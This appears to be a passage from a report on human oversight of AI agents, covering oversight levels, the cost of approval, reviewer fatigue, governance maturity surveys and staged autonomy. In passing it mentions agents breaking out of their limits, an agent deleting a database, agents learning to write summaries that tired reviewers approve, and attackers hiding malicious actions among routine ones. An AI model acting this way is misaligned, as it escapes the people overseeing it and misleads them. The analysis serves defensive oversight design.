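| Supervision within preset limits, plus audit (L3) | There is no time for review, and the action is reversible or independently checkable. Or the action misses only one L4 condition | Blocking a suspicious source, with a block that expires by itself |
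| Approval (L2) | Harm is high or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review | Adding AI-written code that handles logins |
| Advice only (L1) | No good independent check exists, and either harm or exposure to attackers is high | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

At L0, a person does the work. Some decisions always stay with people, including whether to change the system's purpose, widen the agent's limits, replace its model or switch off a control.

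One job can include actions that need different levels of oversight. An agent that tests a company's security may attack an isolated copy of a system under supervision, but it needs approval before it attacks a live one.

The online shop's $40 refund meets two of the four conditions for unattended operation, because the harm is low and the order and courier records provide an independent check. It misses the other two because the shop can rarely get the money back and fraudsters write some of the complaints. Since there is time for a review, the rule requires an employee to approve every $40 refund, which is too strict. If the shop holds refunds for an hour and can cancel them automatically, the refund becomes reversible. It then misses only one condition, and the agent can pay it under supervision.

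Without the hold, even a $5 refund would need approval, because the rule requires approval for any irreversible action that doesn't meet all the other L4 conditions. The rows also overlap. An action that could do great harm but meets the other L4 conditions qualifies for supervision, but its potential harm also places it under approval if there is time. A careful organisation would follow the stricter row. Ghanem presents the framework's central claims as hypotheses that still need testing.

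### Who takes over when the agent cannot continue

Hsu and colleagues grade agents in banks partly by what happens when the agent can't go on.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person, who is involved throughout | Drafts one email to a client |
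| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps, with approval for every material action | The person, who is involved throughout | Fills in a loan application, pausing before it saves anything |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a set trigger occurs | The person, when the agent asks | Closes low-scoring trading alerts and passes on unfamiliar ones |
| T4 | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Accepts or declines card payments within milliseconds |

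If nobody has specified an agent's limits or fallback, it gets the status U, for "unprofiled". The bank must then fix the agent, suspend it or formally accept a high risk.

The tiers show why Hsu and colleagues think a tested safe state may be safer than relying on an unreliable person. At T3, the agent has to recognise that it needs help, and then someone who may have had nothing to do for hours has to respond well. At T4, software blocks forbidden actions even if the agent notices nothing unusual.

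Suppose a payment agent receives a request on a Friday night to pay a supplier's supposed new bank account. A T3 agent will pay if it sees nothing suspicious, but a T4 agent can't if its software allows only accounts that have been on file for at least a month.

The T4 agent has an advantage only with problems that someone has anticipated. If the fraudster changed the supplier's record two months ago, the software will allow the payment, whereas an attentive clerk might have phoned the supplier. The argument also draws on research into other kinds of automation, such as drivers taking over from automated cars, rather than on a comparison of T3 and T4 agents in banks. A bank could make that comparison itself by running drills to see how often its staff respond in time and whether the safe state works.

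### When approval is worth its cost

Both frameworks leave open whether a particular review is worth paying for. Approval saves money when:

**chance of error × catch rate × avoidable loss > cost of review and delay**

The avoidable loss is the part of the loss that stopping the action would prevent. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* describes an earlier test of this kind, an expected-value method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a fault. The method is based on how often each misses a fault or raises a false alarm, how much harm those mistakes do, and how likely a fault is.

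Suppose a company's agent makes 2,000 payments a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. An error loses €400 on each of the 1,900 small payments and €20,000 on each of the 100 large ones. On average, 9.5 small payments go wrong each day, costing €3,800, and one large payment goes wrong every two days, costing €10,000 a day. Reviewing a payment costs €2.

| Option | Saved per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
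| Review all 2,000 payments, catching 10% of errors | €1,380 | €4,000 |
| Review only the 100 large payments, catching 60% | €6,000 | €200 |
| Hold large payments, which cuts the loss on each error to €2,000 | €9,000 | The cost of delay |
| Hold the large payments and review them, catching 60% | €9,600 | €200 and the cost of delay |

The example assumes that someone checking 100 payments catches a larger share of errors than someone checking 2,000, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this. Even if the reviewer caught only 10% of errors, reviewing just the large payments would prevent €1,000 in losses and cost €200. For small payments, the expected loss is 0.5% of €400, or €2 each, so a reviewer who caught every error would only break even.

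The hold saves more than any review, provided the company uses the time to find errors or recall money. It also makes review less valuable, because it cuts the expected loss on a large payment from €100 to €10. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors then saves €6 per payment, which is €2 more than the review costs, while one who catches 10% saves only €1, which is less than the review costs. The hold is worthwhile as long as the cost of paying late, such as a lost discount, is below €90 per large payment.

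Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent test for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Let *q* be the chance that the agent is right, *r* the chance that an error remains after review, *c* the cost of review and *L* the loss from an error. Review is worthwhile when:

***q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L***

With the catch rates above, the threshold is 99.05% for small payments and 99.79% for large ones. The agent is right 99.5% of the time, so the company should let it make small payments without review and review the large ones. A single rule, such as "ask a person whenever the agent is less than 99% sure", would be wrong for one group or the other.

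### What to put into the calculation

When deciding whether to add a human reviewer, a company that already has an automatic check should measure the reviewer's catch rate only on errors that the check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped about 14% of the dangerous commands overall, but only 5% of those that the automatic check had missed.

Small changes in the assumed success rate of human review can greatly change how many cases need it. When *READY or Not* (2026) lowered this rate from 90% to 80%, leaving the evidence about the agents unchanged, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person, so in practice they did not deploy the agent.

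Reviewers also stop correct payments. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of the large payments and each delay costs €100, the company loses about another €100 a day. That loss is too small to matter much here, but it could make review not worthwhile where errors cost less.

Some errors lead to others. If an agent saves the wrong bank details for a supplier, every later payment to that supplier goes astray. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm per unreviewed action rise with the share of actions nobody reviews. Reviewing only some actions can then be the cheapest policy, whereas if the harm per action were constant, it would be cheapest to review all or none. In the model, the best share to review is about a fifth when the starting harm is about a third of the cost of a review, and 92% when it is 80% of that cost. These figures are illustrative,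 and the model assumes that review removes all the harm, which real reviewers don't manage. Still, it shows why changes to bank details deserve more review than their immediate harm suggests.

The form of oversight also has to suit the error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. A manager who approves "pay this month's invoices" won't see that one account number has two digits swapped. A supervisor watching 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day sees a new one about every 14 seconds, which is too fast to check each against its invoice. The supervisor might still notice 30 payments in a row to the same new account, and can stop them if the company holds payments before sending them.

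### Where the cost test fails

The average loss per payment can be small even when a single error could bankrupt the company. Suppose one payment in a million empties the company's account of €1.5 million. The expected loss is €1.50 per payment, so by that measure even a perfect reviewer at €2 per payment would not be worth the money. But at 2,000 payments a day, the company would go bankrupt after about 500 days on average. A cap on payments would prevent this at almost no cost. The company should first set hard limits for critical errors, similar to the minimum test results that Hsu and colleagues propose, and then compare costs only among the options that meet them.

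The test also needs an error rate, and a new agent doesn't have a reliable one. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Invoices from one supplier tend to share a layout, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases. Until the company has enough evidence, it should use a pessimistic estimate.

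The most serious problem is that the organisation doing the calculation may not bear the harm from the agent's mistakes. If the agent pays wages, a missing €400 costs the employer very little once it corrects the mistake, but the employee may already have missed the rent. Michigan's benefits agency could have concluded that human review was too expensive, because claimants bore most of the harm from its false accusations. Including their losses would improve the calculation, but even if others saved more than claimants lost, that alone would not show that the agency may impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

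### The same payments with a reflex agent and a learning agent

Suppose the company can choose between two agents for this job, each with a 0.5% error rate. The reflex agent pays an invoice if it matches an order and a delivery record. The learning agent reads the invoice and any related emails and decides what to pay.

The reflex agent's errors probably share a few causes. For example, it may treat one supplier's credit notes as invoices and pay them all. If so, an audit is worth much more than the errors it finds. If the company audits 5% of the small payments and catches 60% of the errors in them, it has about a three-in-four chance of finding an error within a working week. The audit costs €190 a day. If all the small errors come from one faulty rule, correcting it saves €3,800 a day.

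With the learning agent, finding an error may correct only that one payment. The audit still measures the error rate, and the company has to keep auditing because that rate can change when the supplier updates the model. Reviewers can save the company more if the agent gives a usable estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose the least certain 5% of small payments contain half the errors. Reviewing only those payments, at a 60% catch rate, saves €1,140 a day and costs €190, whereas reviewing all small payments costs more than it saves.

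This works only if the agent's confidence is reliable for the whole payment. Lonkar warns that a program's confidence scores can be reliable for individual words without being reliable for the whole document. A convincing forged invoice may also get a high confidence score. The learning agent therefore needs a separate fixed-rule check of the bank details, and its limits should be set on the assumption that someone will eventually fool it.

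Either agent could make the small payments unattended, with a daily cap and an audit. For both agents, the large ones must be held until a person approves them, because a wrong €20,000 payment costs the same whichever agent makes it.

### Whether any agent should act without approval

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people rise as users give up control. It reviews products and research and considers how autonomy affects values such as privacy, security and safety. It concludes that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms, and prefers semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

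The paper argues against a narrower class of agents than its title may suggest. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. An agent that can only make payments of up to €400 to a fixed list of suppliers falls outside this definition, even if nobody approves the payments. The boundary is less clear for coding agents. The paper's table of levels counts any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include agents that many programmers use every day. Under the definition in the text, though, a coding agent confined to an isolated environment could still be semi-autonomous.

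Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the danger with a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The case is a good argument for human control over a rare and catastrophic decision when people have independent information. It provides little evidence that someone who approves hundreds of routine payments using only the agent's summary would catch mistakes.

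The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is harder to defend. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems looked for software flaws with no human involvement allowed. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and 18 previously unknown ones in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that people chose the targets and set the rules. That supports keeping people in charge of an agent's limits, but not requiring them to approve each step.

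*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes a more cautious version of the objection, arguing that full autonomy is premature for language-model agents in complex real-world settings "at this stage of development". That judgement needs regular updating and will differ between tasks. Better performance alone does not answer the objection, because the 2026 break-ins show that capable agents can still cross boundaries when they have the means.

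### Decisions that may need a person however accurate the machine is

Some people would object to a machine deciding whether to imprison someone or remove a child from a family, even if it never made a factual error. On this view, the person affected is owed a decision-maker who can listen to an unexpected argument, show mercy and answer for the result. Ghanem's argument for keeping authority and accountability with people is more limited, because it doesn't require anyone to approve every case. Ghanem also accepts that a country could change its rules on accountability.

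Requiring a human to make the decision can also harm people. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 3% of 10,000 valid benefit claims and a machine would wrongly refuse 1%. Keeping the decision with officials means that 200 more people are wrongly refused. Someone who insists on human decisions might accept extra errors in prison sentencing, where being heard is part of fair treatment, but they are harder to justify to people who need money for food. An official who signs whatever the computer recommends gives claimants neither a hearing nor a more accurate decision.

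A benefits agency could let the agent grant claims that meet the rules and have a person investigate and decide every proposed refusal. The agency would make some overpayments, which it could limit with caps and audits. A person would consider the case before anyone lost money or faced an accusation, but would need to gather evidence independently of the agent.

### Whether an agent can earn its independence

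The Singapore Consensus takes a middle position. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, depending on the risk and reversibility of the action, and that organisations require approval at first and relax it as the agent proves reliable.

Relying on a track record to remove review is sensible for frequent actions with moderate losses. In the payment example without a hold, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors stops being worth €2 per large payment once the error rate falls below one in 6,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 18,000 independent payments without an error, or 180 days. An update to the model could make much of that record irrelevant. If an error must happen less than once in 100,000 payments, the company would need about 300,000 clean cases, which would take more than eight years. A track record therefore can't justify unattended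 operation when the risk is a very rare disaster, so the justification has to come from limits on the agent.

The record can also be misleading. If reviewers catch 10% of errors and nobody audits the rest, an agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time will appear to be wrong 0.05% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) describe a worse possibility. If developers train the agent using approvals as signs of success, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. An organisation should therefore judge reliability from careful audits rather than approval rates.

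### Whether approval at scale is theatre

Critics of routine approval say it only appears to provide control, because people approve requests without checking them. Ghanem argues that, at high volume, approving every action catches fewer errors than auditing a sample of actions taken within good limits.

Turan (2026) goes further in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, arguing that asking people to review more can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the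 time with 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

The simulation assumes that people tire in this way and does not test whether they do. It used only 125 coding actions, which Turan labelled. Turan also says that the approach does not apply where the correct answer becomes known later, as with bank fraud, because the organisation can then measure how accurate the person and the machine are and use the better one. Payments are mostly like this. The company could plant errors at volumes of 100, 500 and 2,000 reviews a day and measure how quickly its own catch rate falls as the volume rises.

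Ghanem's comparison with audits is not always right either. Auditing 5% of the small payments at a 60% catch rate finds 3% of the errors. Requiring approval for all of them at a 10% catch rate stops more than three times as many errors before the money leaves. The audit costs a twentieth as much, so it finds about six times as many errors for each euro spent. Auditing is the better choice when the errors share a cause that the company can fix, or when the company can recover the money. When each error is separate and permanent, an audit mostly finds losses that the company can no longer prevent or recover.

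Mitchell and colleagues agree that overseeing agents wears people down, but conclude that organisations should redesign the work instead of removing people. They argue that users will not simply adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since a tired reviewer may not read them. They propose, among other things, that nobody should approve work they benefit from, as a sales manager might by signing off the agent's discounts. These changes would not make it practical to review 2,000 payments a day, but they could improve the review of the 100 large ones.

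Without a hold, a reviewer who catches only 2% of errors in the large payments saves enough to cover the €2 cost of review. The company can reasonably keep paying for such poor review, but it should set its caps and holds as if nobody were reviewing.

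## Whether the organisation is ready to run the agent

A company can choose the right form of oversight for every payment and still be unable to carry it out. Holding a €20,000 payment for a day prevents a loss only if someone knows it is waiting, can find out whether the supplier really changed banks, and has the authority to cancel it. *Governance maturity* is the extent to which an organisation has such people, records and controls in working order, rather than just policies that describe them.

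The accountancy and consulting firm EY surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Almost all (98%) said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said it could not detect unauthorised agents in its own systems. Among companies testing or using agents, 47% had bypassed their own governance to meet a deadline.

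### What has to work

| What the organisation needs | What it is for | A quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Knowing which agents exist and what they can reach | Pick a record that software changed last week and find the agent responsible |
| Accountable owner | Setting limits and answering for results | Ask the owner what the agent's daily limit is |
| Enforced permissions | Blocking actions outside the agent's job | Try a forbidden action from the agent's account |
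| Usable records | Finding out what happened and why | Reconstruct one refund from start to finish |
| Competent reviewers | Catching the agent's errors | Plant errors and count how many they stop |
| A tested way to stop | Halting the agent before the harm grows | Time a halt by whoever is on duty |
| Incident response | Limiting harm, telling the people affected and fixing the cause | Rehearse 200 payments to wrong accounts |
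| Control over changes | Retesting after updates and retiring old agents | Ask which version is running and who approved it |

An organisation first needs an inventory of its agents, because nobody can limit or stop an agent they don't know about. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording which tools each agent can call, which data can influence it, which other agents it can create and who is accountable for it. It also warns that heavy governance leads staff to create agents in secret, so registering an agent should be easier than hiding one. For example, a company could issue an agent's credentials as soon as someone registers it.

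A list of AI products would miss many agents. In *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security organisation, found that unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%). The inventory should include scripts that follow fixed rules as well as language-model agents.

Each agent needs its own owner, because responsibility at the top of a company may not reach the person who can change an agent's refund limit. In an IBM-commissioned survey of large employers, 98% of executives said their company had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but they disagreed on who should answer for harm caused by an agent. Only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer (최, *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%*, 2026). In another survey,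 only 15% of IT and security staff said that more than three-quarters of their organisation's agents had a defined owner (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026).

Many organisations would also struggle to investigate an agent's mistake. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere they use agents, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026). If a shop's refund agent logs in with an employee's password and pays a fraudster, the records will show that the employee made the payment.

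The professional body ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 people in auditing, security and related jobs how fast they could halt an AI system after a security incident. It found that 56% did not know and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. An hour would have been too slow for Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Plans for handling AI incidents are often untested too. In a survey of 950 US business leaders by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, one in five had tested their plan, 48% had a written plan they had never tested, and the rest were still writing one or had none (The Global Legal Post, *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*).

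Controlling changes includes switching off agents and software functions that nobody needs any more. Only 21% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring agents, and a forgotten agent can keep its passwords and permissions for years. Knight's losses came from an old function that the firm had left in its software.

### How a maturity scale works

A maturity scale turns a list like this into levels. The consultancy McKinsey uses one of the best-known scales, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon. At level 1, an organisation has developed basic practices for responsible AI. At level 2, it is integrating them, and at level 3, it has all the necessary practices in place. At level 4, it has comprehensive, fully operational practices and uses them to anticipate problems. McKinsey's 2026 version covers five areas: strategy, risk management, data and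 technology, governance, and controls for agents.

An average over such areas can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a company scores 4 for data, 4 for risk management, 3 for strategy, 2 for governance and 1 for agent controls. If each area counts equally, its average is 2.8, above the 2.3 that McKinsey found in 2026, but the company may still have no way to stop an agent.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter method. It rates released versions of agents, not organisations, but the method could work for both. It scores 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and separately grades the evidence for each score. Each level has minimum requirements, so a high total can't make up for a missing safeguard. An agent can earn the first two of seven "stripes" with documents and code, but to earn more it has to show its safety behaviour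 in actual runs.

Naik and colleagues tried the scale on 30 public agents, using only their code and documentation. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 got no rating because the language models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 results stayed the same. Only 11 of 22 stayed the same when the judges saw different evidence, so an assessment can depend heavily on which files the assessor sees. The researchers have not yet tested whether agents with more stripes are safer.

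An organisation can grade its own evidence in the same way. A written shutdown procedure is weak evidence that the organisation can stop an agent. A record of a successful shutdown last month is stronger evidence, especially if an outsider chose the time and watched.

Good evidence that a practice exists doesn't show that the practice suits the agent. *The CASE Framework* (2026) makes this criticism of existing maturity models, which measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them. If Michigan's agency had trained every investigator to use its logic trees and kept perfect records of the results, it would have scored well on these models while still falsely accusing thousands of people.

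Some "maturity" scales measure how independently a company's agents work, not how well the company controls them. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies, uses a scale that rises from AI assistants to agents that monitor and repair software by themselves. A company near the top of that scale may not control its agents any better than one near the bottom.

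### What the surveys found

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, but only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 or higher for agent controls.

The rise may not all be real improvement. The earlier survey, reported in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, had more than 750 respondents and covered four areas, with no separate one for agents. The average could differ because different organisations answered different questions, even if no organisation had changed.

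The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisation's AI work. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of what the rest lacked include clear limits on what agents may decide, live monitoring and full records of agents' actions.

A Drexel University survey of more than 500 data professionals found that 41% of organisations used agents in their daily operations, but only 27% considered their governance mature enough to monitor and manage them. Murugan Anandarajan, a professor at Drexel, described the results in *Companies are already using agentic AI to make decisions* (2026), which Stuff republished.

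These surveys agree that most organisations do not consider themselves ready. They disagree enormously about how often things go wrong.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | People responsible for AI governance, risk or investment | AI-related incidents | About 8% |
| EY | Senior decision-makers at large US companies testing or using agents | AI incidents with material negative effects | 36% |
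| Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by Zenity | 445 IT and security staff | Security incidents involving an agent, past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by Token Security | 418 IT and security staff | Incidents related to agents, past year | 65% |
| IBM | 3,221 executives at large employers in Europe and the Middle East | AI incidents that reached the board or top management, past year | 80% |

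IBM's figure for incidents that reached the board is ten times McKinsey's figure for incidents of any kind, although board-level incidents should be rarer. The surveys must have covered very different companies or defined "incident" very differently. 최 reports that IBM's definition included malfunctioning agents, exposed data, wrong decisions based on AI and security breaches.

The Cloud Security Alliance's rates may be higher than McKinsey's partly because security staff see problems that never reach a governance manager. People who have had trouble with agents may also be more willing to answer a survey about them. Token Security and Zenity both sell products for controlling agents, and each paid for its survey and helped to write the questions. In the Token survey, nobody who reported an incident said it had no material effect on the business. Respondents therefore seem to have remembered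 the damaging incidents and forgotten, or never noticed, the harmless ones.

None of these figures gives the risk of a particular action. A company with one small incident in ten million agent actions counts the same as one whose agents go wrong every week.

### Whether maturity makes agents safer

There are good reasons to think that individual controls, such as a tested backup, let an organisation safely give its agents more freedom. The evidence that a high maturity score makes agents safer is much weaker.

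Nearly all the scores come from organisations describing themselves. In the Token survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see all their agents, while 82% had found previously unknown ones in the past year, so at least half were in both groups. Some of these may have been confident because their searches had worked, but others had probably not adjusted their confidence after finding unknown agents.

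Answers also depend on who is asked. In Grant Thornton's survey, 39% of chief information and technology officers said their workforce was fully ready to adopt AI, compared with 7% of chief operations officers. Of all respondents, 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent governance audit within 90 days, according to *A widening ‘AI proof gap’ is emerging*. Yet when the compliance firm Schellman surveyed 525 Americans who work on governance, nearly three-quarters said they could pass an AI compliance audit, CIO Dive reports. The two surveys asked different questions, but people may also overrate their own work.

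Many of the surveys come from companies that sell help with governance, which gives them a reason to emphasise bad news. McKinsey, for example, says that views of how organisations respond to incidents have worsened, but its evidence is that almost 60% of those affected had "satisfactory or negative" views, which groups satisfied people with unhappy ones. The companies' figures may still be accurate. Drexel doesn't sell such help, and its 27% is close to Deloitte's 21%.

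Better detection also distorts comparisons of incident rates. Suppose one company has ten incidents a year and notices two, while a better-run company has five and notices four. The better-run company reports twice as many incidents despite having half as many. A low reported rate can therefore reflect either few incidents or poor detection.

McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for those without one. Naming an owner may have led to better controls, but larger and richer companies can also afford both. The score also includes governance, so having an owner may raise it directly. Despite the higher scores, the share of organisations reporting incidents stayed at about 8%. Companies also used more AI, so this doesn't show that the controls failed.

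The largest claimed effect comes from a simulation. Acharya (2026), in *Governing the Agentic Enterprise*, ran a five-level maturity model 750 times on simulated businesses. Those at the top two levels had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at the bottom. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how controls work, and the simulation can't show whether those assumptions hold in a real company.

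The evidence for particular practices is stronger. A second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's losses, and a snapshot saved the database that a coding agent deleted in 2025. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, making one agent responsible for safety helped most of the AI teams, although the same may not be true of human managers. In EY's survey, 92% of companies that put planned deployments through formal review found problems, and the reviews changed some deployment decisions. These findings again rely on what executives reported.

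A convincing test of whether an organisation's maturity reduces agents' errors would compare similar workplaces. A company with 40 warehouses could introduce the same controls at 20 of them, chosen at random, and at the other 20 a year later. During that year, outside auditors who didn't know which warehouses had the controls would check equal samples of the agents' actions in both groups and count the errors. The company couldn't rely on the warehouses' own reports, because the controls might help warehouses detect more errors.

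Until someone does this, an organisation should put more trust in a control it has tested than in a high score. The 2026 break-ins by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic showed that expertise is not enough either.

### What each form of oversight needs

*CAGE-1* (2026) links an organisation's controls to what its agents may do. At Level 0, an agent runs only in an isolated test environment. A Level 1 agent can find and summarise approved information, and a Level 2 agent prepares actions for a person to approve. At Level 3, the agent can take limited actions within set bounds. Level 4 adds controls including continuous monitoring, software that enforces the rules during each run, and safe behaviour when something fails. *CAGE-1* recommends that most companies begin at Levels 1 and 2.

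Approval needs less engineering than limited independence, but it needs more skilled people, and some organisations find those harder to get. The four forms of oversight are therefore better treated as different sets of demands than as a ranking from easiest to hardest, which their order here might suggest. The table is a synthesis of the cases and experiments described so far, not a published standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

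| Form of oversight | People | Technology | Test to pass first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Enough reviewers who could do the task themselves and may refuse | Software that holds each action and shows the evidence for it | Reviewers catch enough planted errors at their normal workload |
| Supervision | Someone watching whenever the agent runs | A live display and a stop that works in time | The person on an ordinary shift notices a staged fault and halts the agent |
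| Audit | Staff who can investigate a case independently and get its cause fixed | Complete records the agent cannot alter, and a way to recover losses | Staff reconstruct 20 random actions and reverse one |
| Unattended operation | An owner who sets limits, and someone to call when the agent stops | Enforced limits, automatic stops and a safe state | The agent reaches its safe state without help, and staff restart it correctly |

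All four also need an inventory, an owner, incident response and control over changes. An organisation should work out which form of oversight an action needs, then check whether it can pass the test. If it can't, it should leave the action to people or change the action until it can pass, for example by letting an agent draft payments but not send them.

An organisation can be ready to run an agent unattended but not to review its requests, or the reverse. A small software company with good engineers and no spare staff might be able to run a low-risk agent unattended but not to review 500 requests a day. A law firm with many experts and old software might be able to review the requests but not to run the agent unattended.

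### The same agent in two shops

Suppose two online shops use the same agent to keep 5,000 prices up to date. At nine one morning, the agent's supplier updates the model, and the agent starts publishing trade prices, which are 10% lower, for several hundred products. Each shop gets 20 affected orders an hour, averaging €150 at the correct price, so each loses €300 an hour.

The first shop has a fixed rule that halts the agent if more than 100 prices fall within an hour. It also saves its price list every night and practises restoring it. Staff restore the correct prices within 45 minutes, and the shop loses €225.

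The second shop notices the wrong prices at three in the afternoon, when a trade customer complains. Staff switch the agent off, but they have no old price list and no record of which prices the agent changed. They have to check all 5,000 prices against suppliers' invoices, which takes another 14 trading hours. If the wrong prices stay up until they finish, the shop loses €6,000, almost 27 times as much as the first shop.

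The agent was equally likely to fail in both shops, but a failure would do more harm in the second before someone corrected it. That potential harm should determine how much freedom each shop gives the agent. The first shop can reasonably let it change prices unattended. The second should let it only suggest changes until the shop can undo them, which might take only a nightly copy of the price list and an afternoon's practice.

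The first shop is ready to let the agent handle prices, but not much else. If the agent emails the wrong offer to 10,000 customers, the shop cannot recall those emails by restoring yesterday's price list.

### Why a weak organisation cannot simply add approvals

A manager at the second shop might want an employee to approve every price change. If the agent proposes 600 changes a day and each takes two minutes to check against an invoice, checking them all will take 20 hours a day, or nearly three full-time jobs. If the shop gives the task to one person, the queue will grow or that person will approve changes without checking them. The employee also has to know which customers qualify for trade prices. Temporary staff may lack that kind of knowledge, as HMRC's did.

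Tom Puthiyamadam of Grant Thornton says that central review bodies become overwhelmed and slow work down without reducing risk. He recommends setting policy centrally and having trained reviewers in each division assess the risks. Anandarajan has seen companies add manual checks as their agents spread, and then seen decisions slow down and staff find ways around the process. An approval rule that people routinely avoid creates the false sense of security that Green warns about.

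Requiring approval can still help a weak organisation by slowing the agent down. An agent that has to wait for approval can't publish 5,000 wrong prices overnight, even if the person who approves them in the morning barely looks. But a limit of 50 price changes an hour would do much the same without taking up staff time.

The second shop would do better to give the agent a smaller job. It could start with 100 products, block any price cut above 5% and run the agent only when someone is there to switch it off. One employee could then check every change properly. If an action needs careful review and the organisation can't provide it, the agent should not take that action yet.

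The shop should also look at how it sets prices without the agent. An employee who types in 600 prices a day will sometimes enter a wrong one, and the shop has no old price list to restore in that case either.

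## Removing approval in stages, and putting it back

If an employee checks every action of a good agent, almost all of the actions will be correct, and the organisation will want to stop paying for the checks. It should remove the checks in stages, because each stage produces evidence that the previous one could not, and it should decide in advance what would make it bring them back.

### Four stages

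The table shows how the online shop could do this with its refund agent.

| Stage | What happens | What to show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The agent proposes a decision on every real complaint, but employees decide without seeing it | Someone has investigated the disagreements, and the agent's error rate is low enough for the stakes |
| Full approval | The agent prepares each refund, and an employee says yes or no | Employees catch planted errors, the limits hold and the stop works |
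| Approval of exceptions | The agent pays routine refunds, and fixed rules send the rest to an employee | A random sample of the routine refunds contains few errors and no serious ones |
| Audit | The agent pays everything within its limits, and an employee checks a random sample afterwards | The error rate stays below the owner's limit for as long as the agent runs |

In shadow running, a disagreement between the agent and the employee doesn't show which of them was wrong, so someone has to look into it. That person should also check some cases where the two agreed, because both may have misread the same policy.

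Shadow running can't reveal every problem. Fraudsters have no reason to look for wording that fools the agent while it isn't paying anyone, and the agent doesn't have to deal with customers' replies to its messages. So the shop needs its spending limits and automatic stops in place before the agent handles real money.

At the third stage, the shop might send an employee any refund above $50, any complaint about a recalled product and any claim from a new account. Employees who see only these exceptions will miss refunds the agent got wrong without triggering a rule, so they also need to review a random sample of the other cases.

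Different actions can be at different stages, and some, such as changing a supplier's bank details, may never get past full approval.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent gets a share *p* of its cases wrong. The chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

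**highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean cases**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean cases, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. It needs 300,000 clean cases to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop has 3,000 cases in three days, but a case counts only if someone has checked it properly. If each check takes five minutes, 3,000 checks take 250 hours. Checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 14 people.

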